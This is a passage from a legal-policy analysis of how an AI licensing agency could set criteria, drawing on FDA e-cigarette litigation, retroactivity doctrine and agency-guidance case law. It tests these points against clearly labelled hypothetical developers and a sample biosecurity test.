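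The Court found no change on three of the four points. The FDA had never promised that a company could succeed without rigorous studies. It had recommended comparisons between products without ruling out a comparison with tobacco flavors, and the statute itself requires the agency to consider whether a product presents less risk than others. The FDA's decision to refuse sweet flavors in bottles as well as cartridges was also consistent enough with its earlier enforcement guidance. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* reports that Alito described the agency as "feeling its way toward a final stance" and unable or unwilling to specify what applicants had to provide. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the FDA had instead given companies reasonable flexibility about evidence.

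On the fourth point, the marketing plans, the FDA no longer disputed that it had changed its position, but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference because it had refused applications from other companies with similar plans. The Supreme Court ruled that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test for harmless error and told it to reconsider.

Of the four changes the FDA was accused of making, it had to defend only one as harmless, and that one concerned its plainest advice to applicants. It prevailed on the other three because its advice had been too tentative to contradict. This gives an agency an awkward incentive to tell applicants less beforehand, so that it can be accused of changing less. Alito added that the FDA had not been required to issue its guidance at all. An AI agency could therefore tell developers nothing about material help before deciding Alder's application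 and still satisfy this doctrine. That would be lawful, but it would treat developers poorly, because they have to design a test before they apply.

The Court also held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

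Alito wrote that unless Congress specifies otherwise, agencies are "generally free" to develop standards by rule or by individual order. The FDA could therefore work out the statute's comparative standard while it evaluated applications. The companies had also suggested that the FDA needed notice and comment, but the Court declined to decide that question because it had not agreed to hear it. Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, notes that the Court also left aside outside groups' arguments that Congress had delegated too much power and that the standard was too vague. Hall expected the FDA to rely more on individual decisions, because they may take fewer resources than rules or guidance.

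### Did the FDA need a rule?

In the summer of 2026, the Ninth and Fifth Circuits, ruling within nine days of each other, gave different answers to the question the Supreme Court had left open.

In Drip More's case, the Ninth Circuit held on August 10 that the FDA could ask for comparative evidence without first making a rule, because nothing in the tobacco statute required one. Under the statute, the agency "may" adopt product standards by regulation, whereas it "shall" issue regulations on some other subjects. Drip More pointed out that the FDA had refused over 99 percent of the applications for flavors other than tobacco, and said this looked like a rule. The court answered that uniform results don't necessarily turn decisions into a rule, and that this order affected only Drip More. It also noted that the company's lawyer had conceded that the FDA granted all ten applications that included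 evidence on comparative efficacy.

On August 19, a Fifth Circuit panel set aside the FDA's refusals in seven cases brought by NicQuid and other companies. It held that the comparative-efficacy standard was a substantive rule, which the FDA should have made by notice and comment. The panel found that the standard left the staff no real discretion, applied to an unlimited number of future applicants and was in practice a ban. The Ninth Circuit had concluded from the successful applications that the standard was not a ban, but the Fifth Circuit took the same pattern as proof that the standard determined which applications succeeded.

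The panel also objected to how the FDA had set the standard. It pointed to internal memoranda from 2022 in which FDA officials had decided how to treat menthol products, and concluded that the FDA had formed its policy "behind closed doors" and only then applied it to companies. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, because the case for deciding one application at a time depends on the agency learning something from each, and the FDA took its standard mainly from general research on flavors and teenagers. By then the FDA could hardly claim inexperience, which was one of the reasons Justice Murphy gave in 1947 for deciding case by case.

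The panel relied too heavily on the number of denials, which counted products rather than separate disputes. It thought it implausible that more than a million denials could involve materially similar facts. But the denial Drip More received covered dozens of flavors and strengths, and nobody would expect the FDA to reason differently about Lemon Drops with 3 milligrams of nicotine and Lemon Drops with 6.

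The panel's second ground would matter far more to an AI agency. The panel held that an agency cannot make a substantive standard through informal adjudication at all, meaning decisions without a trial-type hearing on the record. It reasoned that an agency could otherwise avoid both public comment and a formal hearing, which would make the APA's provisions on formal hearings pointless. But those provisions would still have a purpose if informal decisions also created precedents, because they govern how an agency hears a case when Congress has required a hearing on the record. The holding is also hard to reconcile with *Wages*, in which the Supreme Court described the FDA's discretion to develop this same standard while deciding applications without such hearings.

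Most bills would probably let an AI agency decide applications informally. If the panel's second ground prevailed, the agency could not make the reasoning in Alder's order binding on Cedar. It would have to write a rule, hold formal hearings, or argue the point again each time. But the panel accepted that a first decision can influence later ones by analogy when the facts are materially the same. The orders in the three invented cases would have a good chance of surviving on that basis because each explains how its facts differ from those of the previous case, while a staff checklist with a box for "more than ten points" would not.

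Tobacco Law Blog predicted in *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) that the FDA would ask the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court to review the decision. The ruling did not let the companies sell anything. The companies' lawyers acknowledge in Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the FDA may still consider comparative evidence and the court did not reject the standard on its merits.

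### Who takes part and what others can learn

Whatever the courts decide, an individual license decision is a poor way to settle a question that affects a whole industry. When the agency decides what Alder's ten points mean, Birch and Cedar have no right to be heard, and neither do biosecurity researchers or the people an attack might kill. Alder will argue for whatever reading gets its model approved. It may have no reason to point out that average scores are a bad measure, a problem Cedar's engineers might have seen immediately.

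The agency can open its proceedings to the public, since the APA does not forbid it to ask for comments on an application. In May 2026 the FDA invited public comments on two applications from the cigarette company 22nd Century Group, according to Freyr Solutions' *US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Accepts Modified Risk Tobacco Product (MRTP)*. In January, according to Tobacco Reporter, the FDA scheduled a virtual meeting of its outside scientific advisers to review applications for ZYN nicotine pouches. In both cases the companies wanted to advertise their products as less harmful, and the tobacco statute requires public comment on such applications. Congress could also require public comment on the first AI license applications that raise a new question. This would delay the release of a company's model by some weeks.

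Comments are of little use if outsiders can't see the evidence. A developer will regard its test results and safeguards as trade secrets, and details of a biological trial are as dangerous to publish in a license decision as in a rulemaking. If the agency redacts the step at which Cedar's model helped, the next developer can't tell whether its own model helps at the same step. That developer could still learn that the agency counts how many participants finish, and that nine in a hundred was too many. So an order, like a rule, should be based on findings the agency can release.

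The FDA has attracted complaints about secrecy even without such hazards. Convenience stores objected in NACS's *Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* that the agency does not identify the products it has refused, so shops don't know what to take off their shelves. The Tax Foundation complains in *FDA Tobacco Regulation Reform* that little is known about how the FDA evaluates the many kinds of studies it has asked for. Both groups want looser regulation of nicotine, but later applicants would also need the information they say is missing.

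Early applicants also have an outsized influence. If the agency accepts Alder's trial design, later developers will copy it because it is the safe choice, even if a better one exists. A developer can also use an early license as evidence in a later application. The FDA authorized several menthol e-cigarettes after their makers showed that these products helped smokers more than the same companies' previously authorized tobacco-flavored products. A company with no authorized product could not make that comparison. The AI agency could reduce early applicants' advantage by stating in Alder's order that it accepts the trial without preferring it to other designs.

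The small number of applications may be the most serious weakness of this approach for AI. The FDA had thousands of flavors to consider, whereas perhaps five or ten companies train frontier models, and each might submit one or two a year. After three years the AI licensing agency might have decided thirty applications, most of them easy. Its orders could leave large gaps in the criterion, and some would be out of date. A decision about a chatbot that answers questions would be of limited use for judging a system that designs an experiment and runs it on laboratory robots.

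But a small number of applications also has an advantage. The FDA checked only whether one type of evidence was missing, partly because it had millions of products to review. An agency with ten applications a year can read each one in full, including the parts on safeguards. It would then have a much stronger defense if a court accused it of using a checklist instead of judging each application.

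Defenders of individual decisions can also argue that each mistake has limited effects. If the agency misjudges Alder's trial, only Alder loses its license, and the agency can correct itself in the next case without amending a regulation. This is true as long as the agency reconsiders its reasoning in each case. The FDA gave hundreds of companies nearly the same reason in a short time, so if that reason had been wrong, the error would have affected about as many companies as a bad rule would.

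Individual decisions are not always quick either. The tobacco statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide an application, but Drip More waited thirteen months. Altria (2026), which owns e-cigarette and nicotine pouch makers, alleges in a lawsuit that the FDA authorized even the products in a pilot program long after the deadline. An AI agency with few applicants should be faster, but its first decisions will still be slow because, as with a rule, someone has to work out what the trials mean.

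### Juries and license refusals

A developer might argue that a jury, not an agency, should decide whether its model is too dangerous. It would cite *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager in an in-house proceeding. The Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, entitled him to a jury trial in federal court. It reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, that historically only courts of law could impose such penalties, and that the charges closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

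The decision, by its terms, does not cover license refusals. An agency that refuses a license takes no money from the developer and does not punish it for past conduct. It determines whether the developer has met the conditions for a permission Congress created, which is unlike any traditional lawsuit between private parties.

The Fifth Circuit has since extended *Jarkesy*, but to another penalty. On June 30, 2026, in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. HHS*, it struck down an FDA fine against a shop that had sold unauthorized tobacco products. Dickos (2026), in *Barn-Burned*, calls the 2–1 ruling the most severe blow yet to the FDA's power to impose such fines. Seven weeks later, the same court set aside the refusals in *NicQuid* and sent the applications back to the FDA, not to a jury. The companies' main arguments did not involve the jury right, so the case is only weak evidence of how the court would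 rule on that right.

The risk for an AI agency therefore lies in enforcement. If Congress let the agency itself fine a company for releasing an unlicensed model, the company would have a strong argument under *Jarkesy*. Congress could avoid the problem by making the agency sue for the fine in federal court. Revoking a license to punish a developer for lying in its application would be a closer case, because the agency would be responding to past misconduct that closely resembles fraud.

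## Applying a new criterion to a model already trained

A regulation normally applies only to what happens after the agency issues it, but a criterion announced in a license decision usually applies to that decision as well, even if the developer trained its model before anyone had stated the criterion. Courts limit both, and the limits depend heavily on what the agency does to the developer. An agency that demands a new test can probably refuse a license to a developer that hasn't run it, but probably can't fine the developer for not having run it earlier.

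### Rules about the past

In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed its formula for reimbursing hospitals under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. A court struck down the change because the department had skipped notice and comment. In 1984 the department took comments, reissued the formula and applied it to a fifteen-month period that had begun in July 1981. Seven hospitals had to give back more than $2 million. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the hospitals, holding that an agency generally has no power to make retroactive rules unless Congress grants it "in express terms".

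Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, reasoning that the APA defines a rule as a statement of "future effect", so an agency cannot use one to change the legal consequences of past actions. But a rule for the future may make an old decision less valuable, which lawyers call secondary retroactivity. Scalia's example was a tax on future income from trusts that people had set up when such income was untaxed. He thought a court could set aside such a rule as arbitrary if it was unreasonable, for instance if it destroyed the value of a substantial investment made in reliance on the old rule. On this view, an AI agency could require a new test for every model on sale after next January, including models already trained, but could not declare last year's sales illegal.

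Congress can authorize retroactive relief, as it has with certain refunds, and the D.C. Circuit explained in a dispute over electricity prices that calling such relief "retroactive" does not make it unlawful, according to Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Confirms FERC's Section 206 Authority to Reprice PJM Capacity Auctions* (2026). Scalia also suggested that if an agency missed a statutory deadline for issuing a rule, a court might read the statute as allowing a reasonable retroactive rule. An agency that missed the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines could try that argument, but it would be relying on a passing remark by one justice.

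An application that is still pending gets less protection than a completed transaction. When the US government froze Iraqi assets in August 1990, a Canadian company, Bergerco, was owed $2 million for peas and beans shipped to Iraq. On August 15 the Treasury published criteria for licenses to collect such debts from the frozen accounts, and Bergerco applied six days later with a good chance of success. The Treasury tightened the criteria in October and refused Bergerco's application under the new ones in November.

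The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. In *Bergerco Canada v. United States Treasury Department, Office of Foreign Assets Control*, Judge Williams (1997) explained that the original criteria gave the company no right to a license. They provided only that officials "may" issue one, their terms were open to dispute, and the Treasury had written them in haste. Williams assumed that the result might differ if criteria were so clear and firmly established that approval was automatic, or if an agency had promised to decide pending applications under the old ones. He also noted that the old criteria had invited people only to file a simple application. An AI developer would argue that license criteria invite it to spend far more.

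### Standards announced in cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 *Chenery* decision left courts to weigh the harm of applying a new standard retroactively against the harm of defeating the statute's purpose. When an agency applies a new license criterion to a model already trained, the developer may lose money or work because it learned of the standard late. If the agency can't apply the criterion, a dangerous model may be sold because the agency had not thought of the right test sooner.

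The D.C. Circuit turned this balance into a more usable test in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. NLRB* (1972). A Coca-Cola bottler in Dallas had replaced workers who went on strike in 1966. Under the NLRB's settled rule, it did not have to seek out the strikers when jobs came open later, and it filled 242 vacancies without doing so. In 1968 the NLRB changed the rule in a case about another company, then ordered the bottler to give its former strikers back pay for the earlier period. The court listed five considerations:

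- whether the case is the first to raise the issue;
- whether the new standard departs abruptly from settled practice or fills a gap in unsettled law;
- how far the party relied on the old standard;
- how heavy a burden retroactive application would impose;
- how strong the statutory interest is in applying the new standard despite that reliance.

The court refused to enforce back pay for the period before December 1967, when a Supreme Court decision first suggested that the old rule might not last. The bottler had followed its lawyers' advice, had shown no hostility to the strikers, and had offered them jobs soon after the rule changed. The judges also treated the balance as a question of law, on which they owed the NLRB no special deference.

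Courts accept retroactivity more readily in the first case because a party that persuaded the agency to change the law might otherwise gain nothing from the change. That reason applies weakly to licensing, where the agency usually proposes the new test and no opposing party would benefit.

The D.C. Circuit still uses the five factors. In *Crocus Investments, LLC v. FMC* (2022), it started from the general rule that a new interpretation applies retroactively in adjudication, then used the factors to decide whether applying it retroactively would cause "manifest injustice". The Ninth Circuit has a similar test. The Fifth Circuit has declined to adopt the list but weighs the same interests. The July FRONTIER Act would avoid this difference for emergency orders by sending all challenges to the federal district court in Washington.

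Courts look more closely when an agency applies a new criterion by imposing fines. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the case about a company's buyers, Justice Powell allowed the NLRB to change its policy in a decision partly because the agency was not imposing new liability for past actions taken in good-faith reliance on its pronouncements. He added that the case involved no fines or damages. Lawyers have since read that remark as a warning, though he did not say that fines or damages would have changed the outcome.

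### Gorsuch's presumption

Neil Gorsuch proposed stronger protection while he was a judge on the Tenth Circuit. Alfonzo De Niz Robles, who had entered the country illegally, applied for lawful residence in 2007, relying on a Tenth Circuit decision that let people in his position do so. Later that year, in someone else's case, the Board of Immigration Appeals interpreted the statute to require such people to spend ten years abroad first. It applied this interpretation to De Niz Robles in 2013. If he had known of the requirement in 2007, he could have left then and served most of the ten years by the time the court ruled.

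Gorsuch (2015), in *De Niz Robles v. Lynch*, reasoned that an agency applying an existing rule to particular facts acts like a judge, whose decisions normally apply retroactively. But an agency announcing a new general policy acts like a legislature, so courts should presume the policy applies only to the future unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. If agencies could escape *Bowen*'s limit on retroactive rules by making policy in individual cases, they would have a reason to avoid rulemaking. He also doubted that judges could perform the *Chenery* balance, which he compared to weighing a stone against the length of a line.

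The holding now has little application, because it concerned agencies using the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* (May and Myers 2026, *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*). Under *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, sometimes even over a court's own earlier reading. But the argument still applies to an agency that Congress has told to define a term such as "material help", because choosing ten points over five is a policy choice whether the agency makes it in a regulation or in a license decision.

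*Wyman-Gordon* poses a harder problem because it discourages agencies from using a case to announce a standard only for future parties. OnLabor's *The Trouble with Policing Adjudicatory Rulemaking* explains that the main safeguard in a case is argument between the parties, who have little at stake in a standard that won't affect them. Gorsuch answered that nobody had accused the immigration board of evading the APA. An AI agency bound by the APA could not rely on that answer. Applying a new policy to the developer in front of it would go against Gorsuch's presumption, while sparing that developer would risk repeating the NLRB's mistake in *Excelsior*. The Fifth Circuit's August 2026 e-cigarette ruling would avoid the dilemma by forbidding agencies to make such policy in informal decisions.

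### A billion-dollar model and a new trial

Suppose that by January 2028 the agency has published five license decisions, each of which accepted a single laboratory test of the sample criterion. In the test, a technician follows the model's instructions for a harmless procedure, and the model passes if the technician gets no further than they would with a search engine. Dogwood, an invented developer, reads the decisions and spends $1 billion training a model that passes the test. In September the agency concludes that technicians' results are a poor guide to how beginners would do, and it demands a trial with 200 untrained volunteers. The trial costs $15 million and takes six months. Dogwood had expected to earn $100 million a month from the model.

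Dogwood spent $1 billion mainly to have a model to sell, not in reliance on the laboratory test as its lawyers will say, and it still has the model. If it had known in January about the trial, it would have trained the model anyway, but it could have recruited volunteers and booked laboratories in the meantime. If this would have cut the delay from six months to two, Dogwood lost four months of sales, or $400 million, by relying on the five decisions, and it may recover some of that later.

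Dogwood risks losing the billion itself only if the model fails the trial and has to be retrained. But that failure would show that the model helps beginners, so the agency has the strongest reason to refuse when the developer stands to lose the most.

If the agency refuses Dogwood's pending application because the company has no trial results, Dogwood will probably lose in court. If the agency had imposed the trial by regulation, *Bowen* would not bar the refusal, because under *Bergerco* an applicant has no right to the old criteria unless approval was close to automatic. Dogwood could argue that five identical decisions had made approval close to automatic. It could also argue that the regulation was unreasonable under Scalia's test, but its investment in the model is not worthless if the model can still get a license after a trial.

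If the agency instead imposed the trial in the order refusing the license, the *Chenery* balance would favor the agency. Otherwise it would have to license a model based on a test it no longer trusts, perhaps just before thousands of people download the weights. Some of the five factors help Dogwood, since after five consistent decisions the trial does more than fill a gap in the law, and four months of lost sales is a real burden. But the practice is far newer than the one the Dallas bottler had followed, and the statutory interest is much stronger. Powell's warning does not apply, because the agency is not holding Dogwood liable for anything it did.

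Gorsuch's presumption favors Dogwood, because requiring a trial from every applicant is a general policy. But the presumption would entitle the company only to a decision under the laboratory test, and the agency could still refuse the license if other evidence showed the model was dangerous. Whichever legal test a court used, the agency would have to acknowledge its five earlier decisions and consider Dogwood's reliance on them, as *Fox* requires.

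Suppose instead Dogwood trained the model faster and got its license in May. By September it has signed contracts worth $300 million, and the agency withdraws the license because there has been no trial. The withdrawal still affects only future sales, so *Bowen* is not an obstacle even if the agency acts under a new regulation.

A 2026 D.C. Circuit decision supports that view. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, had since 2009 let companies enter the same energy-saving project in up to four consecutive auctions. It then ended the projects' eligibility with approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Affirmed Energy, which had won a place in one auction and expected to bid in more, called the change retroactive. The court disagreed because the order approving the change affected only the future, as Notice & Comment recounts. It also found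 the order neither arbitrary nor capricious, according to Troutman Energy Report's *DC Circuit Upholds PJM's Sunset of EER Participation in Capacity Auctions* (2026). Judge Pan dissented in part. In its *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Affirmed Energy asked the Supreme Court for time until September 18 to seek review.

But Affirmed Energy lost a chance to bid again, whereas Dogwood would lose a permission it already has. Dogwood's reliance is more reasonable than an applicant's, and its customers would suffer too, so the third and fourth factors, and the *Chenery* balance, favor the agency less. The statutory interest is strong if new evidence suggests danger, but weak if Dogwood has already published the weights, because withdrawing the license would not recall the copies. Powell's remark about fines does not cover withdrawal, though a court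 might see some resemblance. Gorsuch's presumption would help Dogwood only if the court focused on its completed application and not on its continuing sales.

The APA gives license holders a protection that applicants don't have. Before starting proceedings to withdraw a license, an agency must give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The agency could therefore probably make Dogwood complete a trial by a deadline, but it would need some sign of danger to stop sales immediately.

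**Imposing a fine.** Suppose instead that the agency seeks $1 million for each of the 120 days on which Dogwood sold the licensed model without a trial. Dogwood should win under every test. A regulation imposing the fine would change the legal consequences of past sales, which *Bowen* forbids without express authority from Congress. If the agency imposed it through a decision, Dogwood would be in much the same position as the Dallas bottler, since it did what the agency had said was enough in its published decisions. The $120 million fine would not make the model any safer, so the statutory interest is slight. Powell also described this situation, and Gorsuch's presumption applies to it most easily because the sales are over.

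Dogwood would lose most of this protection if it had hidden a failed laboratory test, because it would have broken the old standard as well as the new one.

### Giving developers time

Suppose the agency had announced in September that it would require the trial from the following June. Dogwood could sell its model on the basis of the laboratory test while the trial was under way, so the change would cost it $15 million and cause little or no delay. If it ignored the deadline, it would have a weak case against a later refusal or withdrawal, and the agency could seek a fine for sales after June. The *Retail Union* court also created a short transition. It let the NLRB consider back pay only for vacancies after January 15, 1968, which gave employers four weeks to adjust to the Supreme Court decision that had put them on notice.

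Interim licenses would expose the public for nine months to models that had passed only a test the agency distrusted. Other developers would also hurry to file before June. The agency could reduce both problems by limiting interim licenses to, say, twenty vetted laboratories and forbidding developers to publish the weights until the trial was complete. Dogwood would earn less in the meantime, but more than if the agency refused it a license.

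A transition period is simplest to set in a regulation, which can state one date for everyone. If the agency announced the trial in a license decision instead, it could require Dogwood to pass the trial by June as a condition of its license. That would avoid the *Wyman-Gordon* problem, because the new standard would apply to the company in the case. The agency could decide case by case whether to do the same for other developers that had already trained their models. The *Retail Union* court thought *Wyman-Gordon* left agencies free not to apply a new standard retroactively in later cases.

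The agency should be careful about promising that models trained before a certain date will never need the trial. After *Bergerco*, a developer could argue that such a promise gave it a right that no later regulation could remove without express permission from Congress. Any such promise should therefore exclude models for which new evidence suggests a serious danger.

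## Guidance documents and unpublished criteria

An agency that isn't ready to write a rule, and doesn't want to surprise applicants with a new test in a license decision, can publish guidance. Applicants usually follow guidance even though it doesn't bind them, and courts have struggled for fifty years to distinguish it from rules that require notice and comment. The federal government's current review of new AI models is even less formal, because officials have not published the criteria they use.

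### Policy statements and interpretive rules

Section 553(b) of the APA exempts both kinds of guidance, interpretive rules and policy statements, from notice and comment. Suppose a licensing statute contains the sample criterion. If the agency announces that it reads "untrained person" to include second-year biology students, it has issued an interpretive rule, because it explains words that Congress wrote. If it announces that it expects to give the closest scrutiny to models with a gain above five points, it has issued a policy statement about how it will use its discretion.

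A fixed ten-point limit is hard to defend as an interpretation of "material help", because nobody can derive the number from those words. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a dealer in lions and tigers had put a six-foot fence around his compound. A regulation required structurally sound enclosures, and an internal memorandum interpreted this to mean a fence of at least eight feet. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit ruled that the eight-foot minimum could not be derived from the regulation's words, so the department had needed notice and comment to impose it.

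In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency can change its interpretation of its own regulation without notice and comment. The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay, then announced the opposite in 2010 without inviting comments. D.C. Circuit precedent required notice and comment when an agency significantly revised a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because the APA doesn't require comments on an agency's first interpretation, and the same procedures apply to amending a rule as to issuing one.

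The AI agency could therefore decide next year that biology students count as trained after all, and simply publish the new reading. It would still have to explain the change under *Fox*. Publication also wouldn't settle how much weight judges should give the new reading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *Perez* that Congress can also protect people who relied on the old view. Under the overtime law, an employer that followed the department's written interpretation in good faith has a defense against claims for back pay. An AI statute could give developers the same defense against fines.

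### How courts tell guidance from a rule

During a natural gas shortage, the Federal Power Commission announced that it expected pipelines to ration deliveries according to how customers used the gas rather than what their contracts said. Some customers objected that they had had no chance to comment. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. FPC* (1974), the D.C. Circuit upheld the announcement as a policy statement because it did not finally decide anyone's rights. Because the commission had skipped notice and comment, it could not treat the policy as settled and would have to defend it in each later proceeding "just as if the policy statement had never been issued".

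The same court ruled against the FDA in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). The FDA had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in corn, and described it as a guide to when it would prosecute. The court asked whether the statement had a present effect and whether it "genuinely leaves the agency and its decisionmakers free to exercise discretion". It found that the FDA had bound itself, because the agency had used mandatory language and told producers to apply for exceptions, which they would not need if the level were only a guide. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point, arguing that the action level was not a rule because the FDA would still have to prove in court that a particular shipment was adulterated.

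In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit judged a guidance document by how officials used it. The EPA had issued guidance telling state permit offices to demand more frequent monitoring of air pollution in some permits. The last paragraph said the document was only guidance, but the court dismissed this as boilerplate and set the whole document aside. It reasoned that a document is binding in practice if headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads applicants to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply.

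Applied strictly, that reasoning would invalidate much of the guidance that licensing agencies issue, since almost every applicant worries about being refused. The D.C. Circuit has since retreated somewhat. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh gave most weight to a document's actual legal effect. He held that EPA guidance on water permits was not a rule merely because mining companies felt pressure to follow it, knowing that "the writing is on the wall". Applicants could ignore the guidance, and officials could not refuse a permit solely because they had done so.

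### A list of accepted tests

Suppose the AI agency publishes guidance with two ways to satisfy the sample criterion. The first is a laboratory trial in which adults with no university biology must score less than ten points higher with the model than with a search engine. The second is a review in which a panel of virologists must find no step at which the model would enable a beginner to fix a failed experiment.

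If the guidance states that a developer "must" pass one of these two tests, the agency will probably lose in court, even though the developer can choose between them. The EPA offered a similar choice in its guidance on PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Applicants for permission to dispose of PCBs in certain ways could calculate the health risk by either of two methods. In *General Electric v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that the guidance was a binding rule, because an applicant could not use a third method.

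Changing "must pass" to "will satisfy the criterion" avoids ordering developers to do anything, but it would bind the agency to accept the result, and binding itself was the FDA's mistake with aflatoxin. To stay lawful, the agency would write that it ordinarily expects to accept either test, that it will consider other evidence, and that it may ask for more if it has reason to doubt a result. This wording gives less assurance to a developer deciding whether to spend $15 million on a trial, who would much prefer a promise that the result will be accepted.

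The basic difficulty with setting license criteria through guidance is that the more a developer can rely on the guidance, the more it looks like a rule the agency should have made by notice and comment.

The agency's conduct matters as much as its wording. If reviewers reject every application that uses a third test and cite the guidance as their reason, the words "ordinarily expects" won't stop a court from treating the guidance as a rule. The agency has a good defense, at least in the D.C. Circuit, if reviewers explain what was wrong with each alternative. It faces more risk in the Fifth Circuit, which treated the FDA's consistent demand for comparative studies of e-cigarettes as a rule even though no regulation or guidance contained it.

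Successful applicants have no reason to sue over lenient guidance. A biosecurity group might sue if it thought ten points was far too generous, but it would first have to show that the guidance had harmed it or its members.

### Why applicants follow guidance they could contest

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people for *Federal Agency Guidance: An Institutional Perspective* (2017), a study of how guidance works in practice for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). They included agency officials, industry lawyers and executives, and staff of advocacy groups. The interviews are good evidence of why companies follow guidance, but poor evidence of how often they do, because he did not choose the interviewees at random.

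He found that companies feel the strongest pressure when they need government approval before they can act. A factory owner who disagrees with safety guidance can depart from it and argue only if an inspector objects. A license applicant has to persuade the agency first, and earns nothing from the product in the meantime. An AI developer that expects to earn $100 million a month would lose more in a one-month dispute, even if it won, than it would spend on a $15 million trial it thought pointless.

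Companies that deal repeatedly with the same officials also want to keep the officials' trust. Frontier developers would keep returning to the same small group of evaluators, so they would have this incentive. Compliance staff tend to favor following guidance too, partly because their work depends on being able to show that the company did what the agency recommended.

Officials told Parrillo that being flexible about guidance takes work. Somebody has to read the unusual application, decide whether the alternative is as good, and explain the decision to a supervisor. Companies that have already paid to follow the guidance also complain when a competitor gets an exception. An overloaded reviewer will therefore tend to apply the document as if it were binding, even if it carries a disclaimer saying it isn't. Parrillo did not conclude that agencies usually write guidance in order to coerce people.

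ACUS responded in December 2017 with a recommendation that agencies give people a fair chance to argue for approaches other than those in a policy statement, and train staff accordingly. For AI, the most useful step would be to let a developer propose a different test before it trains the model and get a written answer by a fixed date. This would take staff time, but disputes would happen before training, when delay does little harm.

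### The FCC's 28-year policy statement

Licensing criteria in guidance can last for decades and still fail the first time an applicant makes the agency defend them. When several applicants wanted the same broadcast frequency, the FCC had to compare them in a hearing. In 1965 it issued a policy statement listing the factors it would consider, such as whether an applicant already owned other stations. The central and most contested factor became "integration", meaning that the owners would work at the station themselves. The FCC believed such owners would take more interest in the station and respond better to their community.

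Some applicants adapted to the test by giving voting control to a person who promised to move to town and manage the station, while passive investors supplied nearly all the money. The hearings then became disputes about whether that person was really in charge.

Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station license in Selbyville, Delaware. The FCC preferred owners who would manage their own stations, which she did not propose to do, and she argued that this preference made no sense. The FCC dismissed her argument without seriously addressing it. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the preference came from a 1965 policy statement rather than a binding rule, so the FCC had to give her a real answer. The FCC then defended the preference at length.

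The FCC lost again in *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993). Judge Stephen Williams found its preference for applicants who would run their own stations "peculiarly without foundation" and therefore arbitrary. After 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that stations run by their owners served listeners better. A winner could sell the station after a year, and the FCC did not check how many owners kept their promises for even that long. The FCC froze its comparative hearings in 1994, and in 1997 Congress ordered it to auction most commercial licenses instead.

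A regulation could have been just as foolish, and a court could have struck it down for the same reasons. But under *Storer*, the FCC could have refused to debate a valid rule in each license hearing. Because it used guidance instead, every disappointed applicant could challenge the policy, and eventually one did. The FCC's lack of evidence was the more avoidable failure. An AI agency that accepts a laboratory trial should record later outcomes, such as whether models that passed turned out to help beginners, because some developer will eventually ask why the trial is a good test.

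### White House control of guidance

Presidents have repeatedly changed the rules for agency guidance. In October 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13891, directing agencies to put their guidance on searchable websites, treat anything they left off as withdrawn, and take public comments on significant documents. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's revocation but did not expressly restore the 2019 order.

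Executive Order 14192, which calls for repealing ten regulations for each new one, defines "regulation" to include guidance documents and policy statements, so an AI agency could not assume that its guidance would be exempt.

Congress can also cancel guidance. In 2018 it used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a five-year-old consumer finance bulletin on car loans, which was still open to review because the agency had never formally submitted it to Congress.

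### Warnings in place of guidance

An agency can also tell companies what it dislikes in a letter, a speech or a private meeting, without publishing any general statement. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended this method for new industries in *Agency Threats* (2011). A binding rule made while an industry is changing fast may lock in a bad guess. If the agency waits, harmful practices may become too established to remove. A public warning can steer companies in the meantime, and the agency can easily drop it if it proves misguided. Wu thought warnings suited periods of great uncertainty and that formal law should follow once the industry settles.

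Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, replied in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that formal law often never follows. His main example was medical software. The FDA issued a draft policy on it in 1987, revised the draft in 1989, never completed it, and withdrew it in 2005. By then companies had built products and expectations around weak oversight, which made stricter rules harder to introduce. Cortez thought agencies worried too much about acting early, since they could make binding rules with expiration dates or commit to revisiting a rule on a fixed schedule.

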